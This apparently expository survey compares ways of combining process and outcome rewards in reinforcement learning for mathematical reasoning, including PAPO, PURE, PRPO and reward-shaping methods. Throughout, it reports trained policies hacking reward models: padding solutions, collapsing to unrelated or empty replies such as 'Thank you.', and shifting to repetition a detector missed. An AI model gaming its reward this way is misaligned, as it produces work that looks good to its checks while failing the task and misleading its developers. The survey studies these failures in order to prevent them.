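*PAPO* (Tan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on the outcome and process rewards separately. It used 20,000 mathematics problems, with eight responses to each, and tested the resulting models on the 674 competition problems of OlympiadBench. An answer checker supplied the outcome reward. The process reward came from a model judge, GPT-OSS-20B, which read each solution alongside a reference solution and gave it 1 if fully correct, 0.5 if it had minor errors or omissions, and 0 if fatally flawed.

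With the outcome reward alone, accuracy peaked at 46.3% at step 750 and fell to 43.0% by step 1,090. Over the run, the share of uniform groups (all answers right or all wrong), which give no gradient, rose from about 40% to 69%. Some of this rise happened because the policy solved problems more reliably. A policy that solves a problem half the time produces a uniform group of eight less than 1% of the time, compared with 43% at a 90% success rate and 66% at 95%.

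Choosing which problems to train on can reduce this loss without any process score. In *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a small predictor to estimate the policy's success rate on 24 candidate problems, then trained on the six closest to 50% and two chosen at random. For the same number of generated tokens, accuracy on held-out MATH problems rose by 1.7 points for a 0.6-billion-parameter model and 0.8 points for a 1.5-billion-parameter one. These gains were real but small, and doubling the initial learning rate of ordinary GRPO came within half a point of them.

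Training with process reward alone went much worse. In Tan and colleagues' run, accuracy rose to 44.0% over the first 300 steps, close to the peak reached with outcome reward. Responses then grew longer while accuracy stagnated. After step 600, accuracy fell from 29.6% to 2.4% within 100 steps, while the judge's average score approached a perfect 1. The researchers sampled three responses from the collapsed policy to a number theory problem. All three started on the problem, then after 1,500 to 2,000 tokens switched to the same unrelated exercise about perpendicular vectors, solved it, and gave 2 as the answer.

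The judge had access to the reference solution throughout. It had also agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 91.2% of 500 responses, but those responses came from the model before reinforcement learning. A judge can be accurate on ordinary responses and still have a weakness that appears only when a policy is trained against it.

### Adding the scores

The most obvious combination is a weighted sum of the process score $p$ and the outcome $o$:

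$$r=\lambda p+(1-\lambda)\,o$$

In the example, the polished wrong answer scores higher than the careless right one, and has a positive advantage, only when $\lambda$ exceeds two-thirds. A small $\lambda$ therefore seems safe.

In GRPO it is not, because of the division by the standard deviation. If every response in a group is wrong, the reward is just $\lambda p$, and $\lambda$ cancels:

$$\frac{\lambda p_i-\mathrm{mean}(\lambda p)}{\mathrm{std}(\lambda p)}=\frac{p_i-\mathrm{mean}(p)}{\mathrm{std}(p)}$$

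When the responses in a group are all right or all wrong, they get exactly the advantages of process-only training, whether $\lambda$ is 0.9 or 0.01. On problems that the policy never solves, a weighted sum therefore trains it to produce wrong answers that the PRM scores highly.

Ye and colleagues tested such a blend by giving right answers 1 and wrong ones −1, then adding 0.8 times the average step score from a PRM. For all three models they trained, average accuracy over five benchmarks was 1.9 to 7.9 points lower than with the outcome reward alone. Responses grew without limit as the policy filled them with repetitive steps. Yet with step scores between 0 and 1, a wrong response could earn at most −0.2 and a right one at least 1, so padding never lifted a wrong response above a right one. Padding must have helped mainly in comparisons between responses with the same outcome, where the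 PRM score alone determines the ranking.

### Multiplying them

The product $r=o\,p$ gives every wrong answer zero whatever its process score, so the process score matters only among right answers. In the example, after normalization, the sound response gets 1.51, the careless one 0.30, and both wrong ones −0.90.

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a study of training on several rewards at once, gives a general reason to gate an easy reward rather than lower its weight. When one reward is much easier to earn than another, training tends to favor the easy one, sometimes even when its weight is much smaller. In experiments on accuracy and response length, counting the easy reward only when the hard one had passed a threshold worked better than lowering its weight. The experiments did not test process scores, but the same reasoning may apply to them, because a fluent-looking solution is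 easier to produce than a right answer.

The gate did prevent a collapse in Tan and colleagues' experiments, but accuracy peaked at 46.7%, only 0.4 points above outcome reward alone. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) reported much better results in their paper on *PRIME*, a benchmark for answer checkers that is unrelated to the implicit-reward method of the same name. They in effect multiplied two yes-or-no scores, since the policy earned a reward only if a model judge accepted both the answer and the derivation. Compared with checking the answer alone, this raised the accuracy of a 14-billion-parameter model by 8.3 points on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, and by 9.1 points on the 2025 one.

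The two results may differ because the judges differ in how strictly they score a right answer with bad reasoning. If the careless response in the example scores 0 instead of 0.5, its advantage under the product drops from 0.30 to −0.58, and training makes that response less likely. Tan and colleagues' judge gave 0 to only 11 of the 332 right answers in the sample that the annotators checked. Wang and colleagues also had more flawed reasoning to correct, since experts found that 17% of responses to their university-level science and engineering problems reached the right answer through a flawed derivation.

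### Normalising them separately

GRPO normally adds the rewards and then normalises the total, which can erase differences. Liu and colleagues give an example with two responses and two yes-or-no rewards. If one response earns nothing, the other gets an advantage of 1 whether it earns one reward or both. Normalising each reward separately and then adding the results gives it an advantage of 1 for one reward and 2 for both.

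Applied to the four responses, this produces advantages of (2, 0, −2, 0). The polished wrong answer now ties with the careless right one, which is hardly what a developer wants. PAPO, short for Process-Aware Policy Optimization, avoids this by comparing process scores only among right answers:

$$A_i=\frac{o_i-\mathrm{mean}(o)}{\mathrm{std}(o)}+\mathbb{1}[o_i=1]\;\frac{p_i-\mathrm{mean}_{R}(p)}{\mathrm{std}_{R}(p)}$$

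$R$ is the set of correct responses in the group, and the second term is zero if $R$ has fewer than two members. The example then gives (2, 0, −1, −1).

With this change, accuracy on OlympiadBench reached 51.3%, five points above the best result with outcome reward alone, and was still rising after the baseline had begun to decline. Late in training, about 44% of groups gave no gradient, instead of 69%. Tan and colleagues repeated the comparison on five models from 3 to 14 billion parameters, with three runs each, and PAPO scored higher in 28 of 30 model-benchmark pairs. Among the three Qwen2.5 models, the average gain in mathematics grew with size, from 2.1 points at 3 billion parameters to 4.9 at 14 billion. A larger judge with a finer rubric raised the 7-billion-parameter result to 54.7%.

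The team also replaced the judge's scores with random ones, keeping everything else the same, to check whether any extra signal would have helped in groups where every answer was right.

| Score used to compare right answers | Peak accuracy | Accuracy at step 1,090 |
|---|---|---|
| None (outcome reward only) | 45.0% | 43.0% |
| Judge's score (PAPO) | 50.0% | 49.7% |
| Random, three levels | 42.4% | 37.4% |
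| Response length | 47.0% | 40.5% |

Random scores hurt performance, so the content of the judge's scores matters. Rewarding length alone temporarily beat the outcome baseline, which suggests that some of PAPO's early gain may come from longer solutions.

PAPO must have beaten the product because of how it treats groups that contain both right and wrong answers. When every outcome in a group is 1, the product is $p$ and PAPO's outcome term is zero, so both methods compute the advantage as $(p_i-\mathrm{mean}(p))/\mathrm{std}(p)$. This rules out one of the two explanations Tan and colleagues offer, that the product still gives groups of right answers almost no advantage when their process scores are similar. Restoring the signal in all-right groups is also not enough to explain PAPO's gain, because the product restores it too and gained almost nothing.

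Their other explanation is that, in those mixed groups, the gap between right and wrong dominates a single normalisation and obscures differences in quality. The example partly fits this, since the two right responses are 1.21 apart under the product and 2 apart under PAPO. But one of the team's own ablations fits it badly. This variant kept the two terms separate and normalised the process score over the whole group, with wrong answers at 0. Its advantage is therefore the outcome advantage plus the product's advantage, or (2.51, 1.30, −1.90, −1.90) in the example. The right responses are again only 1.21 apart, and the gap between right and wrong is twice what it is under the product, so differences in quality should be obscured even more, yet this variant reached 49.6%.

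Like PAPO, the variant adds a full outcome term to the process term. This makes advantages larger in mixed groups, where the answer checker affects them, than in all-right groups, where only the judge does. Each update therefore depends more on the mixed groups. The product gives both kinds of group the same weight. This difference in weighting may matter as much as the finer distinctions among right answers, but the paper has no experiment that isolates its effect.

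PAPO gets no training signal from a group in which every answer is wrong. Rezaei Ravari and colleagues wanted to use those groups, so their method, PROGRS, also compares wrong answers with one another. It centres the wrong answers' process scores by subtracting their average from each one, and leaves the right answers' process scores unchanged. It then multiplies all the process scores by a weight and adds them to the outcome advantages. With a weight of 1, the advantages in the example become (2, 1.5, −1.25, −0.75). Without centring, the polished wrong answer would get 0.

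On a 1.5-billion-parameter model, PROGRS scored 74.9% on MATH-500 with eight responses per problem, compared with 68.4% for outcome reward alone and 67.8% for PROGRS without centring. At 7 billion parameters, PROGRS also led on MATH-500, but on problems from the AMC 2023 competition it scored 57.0%, compared with 66.0% for one of the outcome-only baselines.

The paper presents centring as a way to reduce noise that leaves the average update unchanged. That would hold for a constant subtracted from every response, but centring subtracts it only from wrong ones. For a group of $K$ responses,

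$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i\,\text{wrong}}\nabla\log\pi(y_i\mid x)\Big]=K\,\nabla P(\text{wrong}\mid x),$$

which is not zero while the policy can still improve. Centring therefore adds a direct push away from wrong answers, and this probably explains much of its effect. In an all-wrong group the more polished answers still get positive advantages, so PROGRS relies on the PRM most on the problems that the policy finds hardest.

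### Filtering responses

The process score can also be used to select training responses, without being part of the reward. Ye and colleagues' method, PROF (Process Consistency Filter), samples more responses than it needs and ranks those with right and wrong answers separately by their average PRM step scores. It keeps the highest-scoring right responses and the lowest-scoring wrong ones, balancing the number of each as closely as possible. GRPO then trains on the kept responses using outcome rewards alone. If PROF keeps two of the four example responses, these are the sound right answer and the careless wrong one. A variant uses the PRM only on right answers and drops wrong ones at random.

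| Starting model | Outcome only | Weighted sum | PROF, right answers ranked | PROF, both ranked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 37.2% | 35.3% | 40.2% | 39.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.9% | 47.3% | 50.6% | 51.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 23.6% | 15.7% | 25.4% | 22.7% |

Ye and colleagues report a gain of more than 4 points in their abstract, but this is over the weighted sum, a weak baseline that did worse in these tests than using no process score. Against outcome reward alone, the better version of PROF gained between 1.8 and 3.0 points, though it generated eight responses per problem and the baseline generated four. In a further test with estimated compute held equal, PROF still led by almost 2 points, and dropping responses at random did only slightly better than plain GRPO, so using the PRM to select responses does seem to contribute.

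Those choices were far from precise. Ye and colleagues had Claude examine correct answers that the 7-billion-parameter model gave before training, and Claude found flawed reasoning in 26% of them. Discarding the half with the lowest PRM scores removed 66% of the flawed answers, compared with the 50% expected from discarding half at random. After training, Claude found flaws in 6% of correct answers from the model trained with PROF and 8% from the one trained with plain GRPO.

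A filter limits how much a policy can gain by exploiting the PRM, because a high step score can keep a correct response in the batch but cannot raise its reward. Some incentive remains, though. As the number of sampled responses grew, with four still kept, accuracy rose and then fell, and it fell sooner when the PRM ranked incorrect responses as well as correct ones. On the Llama model, ranking both did worse than using outcome reward alone. The PRM was trained on solutions by Qwen models, so it may not have been able to rank Llama's incorrect responses reliably. PROF also gets no signal when a group's responses are all correct or all incorrect, because the ones it keeps have equal rewards, but sampling eight responses instead of four makes such groups rarer.

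### A case where process reward won

Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, found nearly the opposite of all this. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a half-billion-parameter model, on GSM8K's grade-school math problems, using GRPO and a weighted sum.

| Weight on process score | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 (process only) | 63.73% |
| 0.9 | 61.10% |
| 0.5 | 57.40% |
| 0.1 | 49.30% |
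| 0 (outcome only) | 53.75% |

Process reward alone beat outcome reward alone by ten points, with no collapse.

GSM8K comes with worked solutions, which made possible a process score that is much harder to fool, without a PRM or judge. The score was the share of a response's steps whose calculations matched the worked solution, with a penalty for responses more than 1.5 times the reference length. The last calculation in such a solution usually produces the answer, so a wrong response would rarely get full marks, and cases like the example's polished wrong answer almost disappear. Checking steps against external evidence also helped Qiu and colleagues train data-analysis agents. Their PRM runs code to check each step against the actual data, and training with it beat outcome reward alone. Matching a reference would work less well on competition problems, where a sound solution may share few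 calculations with the official one.

Model size probably contributed too. Small models fail many problems, and if one succeeds on a tenth of its attempts at a problem, five samples (the number Palandye and colleagues used) will all be wrong 59% of the time. The model then learns nothing from the outcome reward, while a process score still separates better attempts from worse ones. But size can't be the main explanation, because Ye and colleagues' weighted sum also hurt a 1.5-billion-parameter model, though that model was already specialised in mathematics.

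Another difference is the length of the run. Palandye and colleagues trained for 580 steps with 64 problems per step, or about 37,000 problems counting repeats. Tan and colleagues used 128 problems per step, so their process-only run had covered about 38,000 by step 300, when its accuracy was 44.0% and responses were only starting to lengthen. If they had stopped there, process reward would have looked like a reasonable choice. Their policy could also generate up to 8,192 tokens, compared with 1,024 in the GSM8K study, which left far more room for padding.

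Each accuracy in the GSM8K study comes from a single run. A ten-point gap is too large to be sampling error from the 1,319 test questions, but we don't know how much results vary between runs. The dip at a weight of 0.1 may well be chance. At that weight, uniform groups get the same advantages as in process-only training, and mixed groups get nearly the same advantages as in outcome-only training. Both kinds of training worked better on their own. Palandye and colleagues suggest that the two signals conflict, which is possible, but repeated runs would be needed to show it.

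The process-only policy also showed signs of padding. On a sample of 45 questions, the length of its solutions differed from the reference by 6.5 steps on average, compared with 3.6 for outcome-only training. Only 64% of its steps matched the reference, versus 77% for outcome-only training, even though this share was what its training rewarded. Only 22% of its solutions were logically well formed, versus 40% for outcome-only training. Shifting a tenth of the weight to the outcome lowered accuracy by 2.6 points but raised the share of well-formed solutions to 60%.

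## Assigning credit to each step without inviting reward hacking

To show the policy which step went wrong, a developer has to give each step its own advantage, and must first decide how much of the later reward to count towards each step. Reinforcement learning normally credits an action with all the reward that follows it, since the benefit of an opening move in chess may appear only at the end of the game. A step's return is the total reward from that step to the end of the response, and its advantage is that return minus a baseline.

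### Adding up the scores that follow

Suppose a four-step solution starts well, goes wrong at step 3 and ends in a wrong answer. A PRM that scores steps between −1 and 1 gives it 0.9, 0.8, −0.7 and −0.6.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRM score | 0.9 | 0.8 | −0.7 | −0.6 |
| Return, summing all later scores | 0.4 | −0.5 | −1.3 | −0.6 |
| Return, minimum rule | −0.7 | −0.7 | −0.7 | 0 |

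With a baseline of zero, summing the scores makes the first step more likely even though the solution fails. That is harmless in itself because the first step was sound, but the policy can also raise this return without solving anything. Adding two more opening steps that each score 0.9 would raise it from 0.4 to 2.2, and stopping after step 2 would raise it to 1.7. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) lists bias in credit assignment as a separate cause of reward hacking, alongside biases such as a preference for long responses.

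In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) used PPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model on MATH problems, adding step scores from a process reward model (PRM) to a reward for the right answer. The model became less accurate than one trained with the right-answer reward alone. Its responses broke up into more and more short steps, until some steps were a single word or an emoji. One response earned a return of 146.42, although a right answer added only 1. The PRM gave the worst padding low scores, such as 0.13 for a step consisting of the word "nothing", but because these scores were still positive, adding such steps increased the return.

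Gao and colleagues proposed two fixes, Clip and Delta. Clip subtracts a threshold from every score and caps the result at zero, so a step's reward is never positive. Delta gives each step the difference between its own score and the next step's. When these differences are summed, the later scores cancel, so each step's return equals its own score however many steps follow. Both methods stabilised training on models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters.

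### Counting only the worst step

PURE, short for Process Supervised Reinforcement Learning, replaces the sum with a minimum. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, started from the way developers use PRMs to choose among finished solutions, which is usually to judge each solution by its lowest step score. They gave training the same objective. If $r_1,\dots,r_n$ are the step scores and step $w$ has the lowest, the return of step $t$ is

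$$G_t=\begin{cases}\min(r_t,\dots,r_n) & \text{if } t\le w\\ 0 & \text{if } t>w\end{cases}$$

Steps up to the worst one all receive its score as their return because they led to it. Later steps receive zero because they cannot change the minimum. In the example, adding opening steps that score 0.9 no longer helps, since every return up to step 3 stays at −0.7.

To avoid rewriting the training code, the team reweighted the scores and then summed them as usual:

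$$r_i^{*}=\frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n}e^{-r_j/T}}\;r_i$$

The fraction gives most of the weight to the lowest scores, and as the temperature $T$ approaches zero, it puts all the weight on the worst step. At the team's setting of $T = 0.1$, the returns in the example are −0.67, −0.67, −0.67 and −0.16. Step 4 still gets some of the penalty because its score is close to the worst.

This protection makes credit assignment less precise, because the minimum rule penalises the sound first step as heavily as the error at step 3, much as an outcome reward would.

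Cheng and colleagues trained three Qwen2.5 models on about 8,000 MATH problems, with a PRM they had trained on the human labels in PRM800K. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, summed returns made training collapse at step 25, even with some known answers in the mix. By step 80 the model averaged about 30% on five mathematics benchmarks, down from 39.5% before training. The minimum rule gave much better results:

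| Reward | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 38.6% | 39.5% | 33.5% |
| Verifiable reward for every problem | 43.8% | 48.3% | 40.6% |
| Process reward only | 45.6% | 49.3% | 40.3% |
| Process reward, plus verifiable reward for a tenth of problems | 47.6% | 53.3% | 43.3% |

The runs with process rewards also matched the accuracy of verifiable rewards on MATH-500 in about 30% as many training steps. However, 4.5 points of the 53.3% score's five-point lead over verifiable rewards come from AMC 2023, a set of only 40 questions, where the model trained with the combined reward got nine more right. Averaged over the other four benchmarks, the two are less than a point apart. The gains on the other two models are smaller but more evenly spread, so they are better evidence that the combination helps.

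These figures also come from the best checkpoint saved during each run, which makes process reward alone look better than it is. In the run that used only process reward, the PRM's scores kept rising after step 270 while the share of correct answers fell sharply. The team saw reward hacking in every run that used only the PRM, and it took three forms.

Under summed returns, the policy learned to discuss how to approach a problem without solving it. The PRM scored these opening remarks higher than the calculations that followed, so training favoured the remarks and suppressed the calculations.

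Another policy learned to write its whole solution as a single step because the team had subtracted a baseline once per step. Suppose two solutions each earn 0.6 and the baseline is 0.1 per step. A solution with three steps ends up with 0.3, while one with ten steps ends up with −0.4. The team fixed this by calculating the baseline over tokens and dividing by the maximum response length, so that the number of steps no longer mattered.

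The collapse at step 270, under the minimum rule, was of a third kind. The policy replied with "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing at all. A PRM of this type scores steps from left to right, with no information about whether more will follow, so it did not mark down a harmless opening. The minimum rule does not protect against this, because a response with no bad steps has a high minimum. Known answers help because "Thank you." is never the right answer to a mathematics problem, and training stayed stable when 800 of the 8,000 problems had them.

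The balance between the two rewards still mattered. When the team doubled the process reward on Qwen2.5-7B, training with the same mix of answers collapsed at step 365. Wrong responses had been long and repetitive for some time without doing much damage. At step 361, a few repetitive responses also reached the right answer, and the checker rewarded them. Within five updates, the policy had learned to repeat itself. The team tried giving repetitive responses zero reward, but the policy shifted to kinds of repetition that their detector missed.

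### Shifting step scores by the outcome

Ding, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *PRPO*, object that the minimum rule throws away most of what the PRM reports, especially the high scores. Their method, Process Relative Policy Optimization, keeps every score and moves all the scores in a response up or down according to its outcome:

$$A_t=\frac{r_t-0.5}{0.289}+\big(o-\mathrm{mean}(o)\big)$$

Here $r_t$ is the PRM's score for the segment containing token $t$, and $o$ is the outcome reward, 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, with a penalty for long responses. The mean is over the group. The constants 0.5 and 0.289 are the mean and standard deviation of a score uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Later scores do not count towards earlier segments, so padding a response cannot build up a large return for its opening segments.

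If half the group is right, a segment with a PRM score of 0.9 gets an advantage of 2.38 in a right response and 0.38 in a wrong one. Training therefore still reinforces a high-scoring segment of a failed solution, which is desirable if the segment is sound but harmful if the PRM is mistaken. In a group of eight, ignoring the length penalty, a wrong outcome outweighs a perfect PRM score only when the other seven responses are right. As with a weighted sum, the advantage depends only on the PRM when all the responses in a group are right or all are wrong.

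The fixed constants were important. Normalising against the other scores in the group worked about as well at first, reaching 64.0% on MATH-500, but accuracy fell to nearly zero from the sixth pass through the data, probably because the group's scores bunch together as the policy improves. If four segments score 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 and 0.85, group normalisation gives the last one −1.73, as if it were a serious mistake, while the fixed constants give it 1.21. The team also trained a 7-billion-parameter model on process advantages alone, and its responses shrank to short, meaningless strings. They suggest that penalties on early segments make the policy less likely to continue at all, though they say their mathematical argument for this is incomplete.

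With Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, PRPO raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 61.2% under GRPO to 64.4%. PURE reached 64.2%, and adding the average PRM score to the outcome reward reached 64.0%. One question is worth 0.2 points on this benchmark, so the three ways of using a PRM are effectively tied. On the 7-billion-parameter model, PRPO scored 72.0%, PURE 71.4% and GRPO 69.8%. The results support using a PRM more clearly than they support any particular way of spreading its scores.

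How the developer divides a response into segments mattered far more. PRPO divides it at up to five points where the policy is most uncertain about the next token. These points tend to fall on words such as "however" that begin a new line of thought.

| Where the response is cut | Accuracy on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| At points of high uncertainty | 64.4% |
| Into equal lengths | 29.8% |
| At random | 2.4% |

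Both cruder methods left the model well below the 49.8% it scored before training, with four worked examples in its prompt. Ding, Lv and colleagues say that a badly placed segment can contain both correct and incorrect reasoning, so any score for it rewards a mistake or punishes a sound step. This explains why both methods did poorly, but not why random cuts did so much worse than equal ones. A PRM trained on complete steps may also give unreliable scores to fragments that begin and end mid-sentence.

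The PRM increased the average training step from 46.8 seconds to 80.8 seconds. The team trained the policy on eight H200 chips and ran the PRM on another eight, so each step used about 3.5 times as much chip time as it did without the PRM. Three training runs could share one PRM at 84.0 seconds per step, which lowers the chip time per step to about 2.4 times that baseline. The paper does not test whether GRPO could have gained as much from the extra chips, for example by sampling more responses.

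### Adding rewards without changing the goal

PURE and PRPO limit what a policy can gain from the PRM, but neither guarantees that the policy that maximizes the combined reward also gets the most answers right. Much older research on reward shaping looks for extra rewards with that guarantee.

Klassen's (2016) lecture slides on reward shaping illustrate the problem with a bicycle that has to reach a goal. The bicycle loses 1 point for each move and earns 100 for reaching the goal. To speed up learning, the designer adds a bonus of 3 points for every move towards the goal. A forward move now earns 2 points and a backward move loses 1, so the bicycle can go forward and back forever, gaining 1 point each time. Something similar happened in a 1998 experiment. Researchers rewarded a simulated bicycle for heading towards its goal but did not penalise it for heading away, and it rode in circles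 around its starting point.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, solved this by making the bonus depend on position. They give each state $s$ a potential $\Phi(s)$, which can be any number, and pay the change in potential for moving from $s$ to $s'$:

$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less, and is usually 1 for language models. If the potential rises by 3 with each move towards the goal, a backward move now loses 3 as well as the usual 1. The forward-and-back loop therefore loses 2 in total, which removes the incentive to repeat it. When $\gamma=1$, each intermediate potential is added once and subtracted once over an episode, so the bonuses sum to the final potential minus the initial one. The policy cannot change where it starts, so if every possible ending has a potential of zero,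 it cannot change the total bonus, and the best policy is the same with or without the bonus. The paper also proves that no other form of bonus is safe in general without further assumptions about the task.

A PRM's scores depend on everything in the response so far, and they are not differences in a potential. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) introduces Generalized Reward Matching (GRM), a method that converts almost any bonus into a safe one. The agent receives each bonus as usual, and GRM subtracts it exactly once later in the episode, with an adjustment for discounting. The designer can choose when to subtract it.

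Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Process Reward Model Hacking When Training Large Language Models*, adapted this to PRMs by spreading the repayment evenly. If $F_t$ is the PRM's score for step $t$ and $\bar F$ is the mean score over the $n$ steps of the response, step $t$ receives $F_t-\bar F$, and

$$\sum_{t=1}^{n}\big(F_t-\bar F\big)=\sum_{t=1}^{n}F_t-n\bar F=0$$

The four scores in the earlier example have a mean of 0.1. Subtracting this mean gives adjusted scores of 0.8, 0.7, −0.8 and −0.7, which add up to zero. The total reward for any response therefore equals its verifiable reward, regardless of the PRM's scores.

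The team checked this on the VersaPRM dataset, which has about 84,000 solutions to 5,750 questions from many subjects, with each step labelled 1 if good and −1 if poor. For each question, they found the solution with the highest total reward. They also tested Delta and a second method of their own, ADOPS, which changes the process scores only where a wrong answer would otherwise match a right one or one right answer would outscore another. The figures are percentages of all solutions.

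| Process reward | Right, highest total | Right, lower total | Wrong, highest total | Wrong, lower total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified sum | 7.4 | 44.8 | 3.2 | 44.6 |
| Delta | 51.6 | 0.6 | 13.5 | 34.2 |
| GRM | 52.2 | 0 | 0 | 47.8 |
| ADOPS | 52.2 | 0 | 0 | 47.8 |

With the unmodified sum, 30% of the solutions that came top were wrong. Most right solutions did not come top, presumably often because another right solution had more good steps. Under Delta, 13.5% of the top solutions were wrong. Nearly every right solution came top, so many of these wrong ones probably belong to questions that no solution got right, where no right solution could have come top.

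This analysis uses a fixed dataset, with no policy training, so it shows that summed step labels create an incentive to hack, but not whether a policy would act on it. The rows for GRM and ADOPS are perfect by construction, because once the process scores in a response add up to zero, a right answer totals 1 and a wrong one totals 0. The table therefore cannot show whether the adjusted scores help a policy learn.

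### Why an unchanged optimum is not enough

Guaranteeing that the best policy stays the same doesn't ensure that training will find it. In 2024, Forbes and colleagues described an extreme case in which the method subtracts each bonus at the moment it is added. The best policy is unchanged, but only because the agent never receives any bonus.

Their experiments include less obvious failures. In one, an agent had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 moves, with a bonus for visiting places it had seldom been. Without the bonus, it never learned the task. With an ordinary bonus, which isn't guaranteed to preserve the best policy, it learned to finish in about 60 moves, some of them spent collecting extra reward. The team also tested six versions of the bonus that do have this guarantee. The agent finished in about 37 moves with three of them and in 52 with another, but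 never learned the task with the other two. The versions differed in how long the agent kept each bonus before losing it, and in whether the team first subtracted the average bonus.

In Q-learning, an agent keeps a running estimate of how much reward each action will bring. Wiewiora (2003) showed in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that adding a potential-based bonus has exactly the same effect as starting with different estimates. Good initial estimates speed up learning, but if the initial estimates are too low, the agent may take exponentially long to reach the goal for the first time.

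GRPO and similar methods keep no such estimates, but a comparable result follows from the formula. With $\gamma=1$ and a final potential of zero, the bonuses from step $t$ onwards add up to $-\Phi(s_t)$, so the return of that step is

$$G_t=o-\Phi(s_t)$$

The potential $\Phi(s_t)$ is already fixed when the policy chooses step $t$, so it acts as a baseline. It can make training less noisy, particularly if it accurately estimates the chance of success at that point, but on average it does not change the direction of the update. A true potential is therefore safe for a policy trained this way.

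Subtracting the mean is less safe than the guarantee suggests for policies trained step by step. The PRM's adjusted scores affect training only if each step gets its own return. If the developer instead gives every step the response's total reward, the adjusted scores cancel out. If the policy pads the failed solution from the start of this section with two empty closing remarks, and the PRM scores each of them 0.9, the mean rises to 0.37.

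| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Padding | Padding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRM score | 0.9 | 0.8 | −0.7 | −0.6 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Score minus mean | 0.53 | 0.43 | −1.07 | −0.97 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Return | 0 | −0.53 | −0.97 | 0.10 | 1.07 | 0.53 |

The response's total reward does not increase, since its adjusted scores still add up to zero. But the padding has the highest returns, so training with a baseline of zero would make it more likely. A step's return excludes all earlier rewards, on the assumption that the step cannot affect them. That assumption fails here because each high-scoring remark raises the mean, which lowers the adjusted score of every step before it, and the remark's own return does not include that loss.

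The 2024 version of GRM prevented this by letting a correction use only bonuses the agent had already received. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the method the same way. The 2026 version of GRM drops that condition to simplify the formula. The proof about total reward still holds, but the usual step-by-step update no longer follows total reward. Only a training run could show how much this matters.

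### Tying step scores to the chance of success

Conditional reward modelling (CRM) also borrows from reward shaping, but it changes what the PRM learns to predict. Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, train a model to estimate $h(t)$, the probability that the reasoning goes irreparably wrong at step $t$, given that it was sound until then. The chance that a solution of $T$ steps is right is the chance that it survives every step, and the reward for each step is the logarithm of its own factor:

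$$S(T)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\big(1-h(t)\big),\qquad r_t=\log\big(1-h(t)\big)$$

If the three steps of a solution have failure probabilities of 0.05, 0.5 and 0.1, their rewards are −0.05, −0.69 and −0.11. These add up to −0.85, the logarithm of an estimated 43% chance of success. No reward can be above zero, so padding the solution with extra steps can't increase the total.

The team derives this reward from a potential, $\log S(t)$, and cites the theorem of Ng, Harada and Russell. However, the theorem's guarantee does not apply here, because it requires the final potential to be the same for all responses, and $\log S(T)$ differs between them. In the runs without verifiable rewards, there is also no original reward to preserve. The policy maximises the model's estimate of its own success, so the method's safety is limited by how reliable that estimate is.

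The estimate worked well in practice. The team trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 57,000 mathematics problems and tested it on six benchmarks. The averages below are calculated from the individual benchmark scores, and the last column leaves out three competitions with only 30 or 40 questions each.

| Reward | All six benchmarks | Three larger benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PRM | 36.9% | 46.8% |
| PURE, process reward only | 42.2% | 47.8% |
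| Verifiable reward only | 43.7% | 50.9% |
| CRM, process reward only | 48.5% | 52.4% |
| PURE with verifiable reward | 46.7% | 54.6% |
| CRM with verifiable reward | 49.7% | 55.2% |

With the ordinary PRM, the policy's reward climbed quickly while its responses became repetitive and its accuracy fell. The policy trained with CRM did not have these problems, and it beat the one trained on verifiable rewards without needing known answers during reinforcement learning. Training the reward model did require known answers, since its data recorded which solutions were right and where the others first went wrong. The lead over verifiable rewards is 4.9 points across all six benchmarks but only 1.4 across the larger three. Scores on the small competitions are noisy. Adding verifiable rewards to CRM lowered its score on the 2024 AIME from 43.3% to 33.3%, a difference of three questions.

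### Using step scores only when every answer is wrong

*VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) uses plain GRPO with the answer checker's rewards when a group contains both right and wrong answers, and uses the PRM only when every answer is wrong. PAPO, by contrast, uses process scores only among right answers. Groups with only wrong answers are common on hard problems. Before training, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct failed every attempt at 45.6% of MATH problems, and one pass of GRPO through the data reduced this only to 39.9%.

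In these groups, VeriGate gives each step the sum of its own and all later PRM scores, then normalises the sums over all the steps in the group. The paper proves that adding the same amount to every sum, or multiplying every sum by the same positive number, leaves the advantages unchanged. It presents this invariance as protection against reward hacking, but padding does not change every sum equally. In a ten-step response where every step scores 0.5, the sums fall from 5 at the first step to 0.5 at the last. Early steps therefore tend to get positive advantages and late steps negative ones, whatever their quality. Longer responses also have larger sums.

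The gate appears to be the main check on reward hacking. The following averages over six benchmarks are for the 1.5-billion-parameter model. Dr. GRPO is GRPO without the division by the standard deviation.

| Training signal | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| GRPO, no PRM | 24.8% |
| Dr. GRPO, no PRM | 26.6% |
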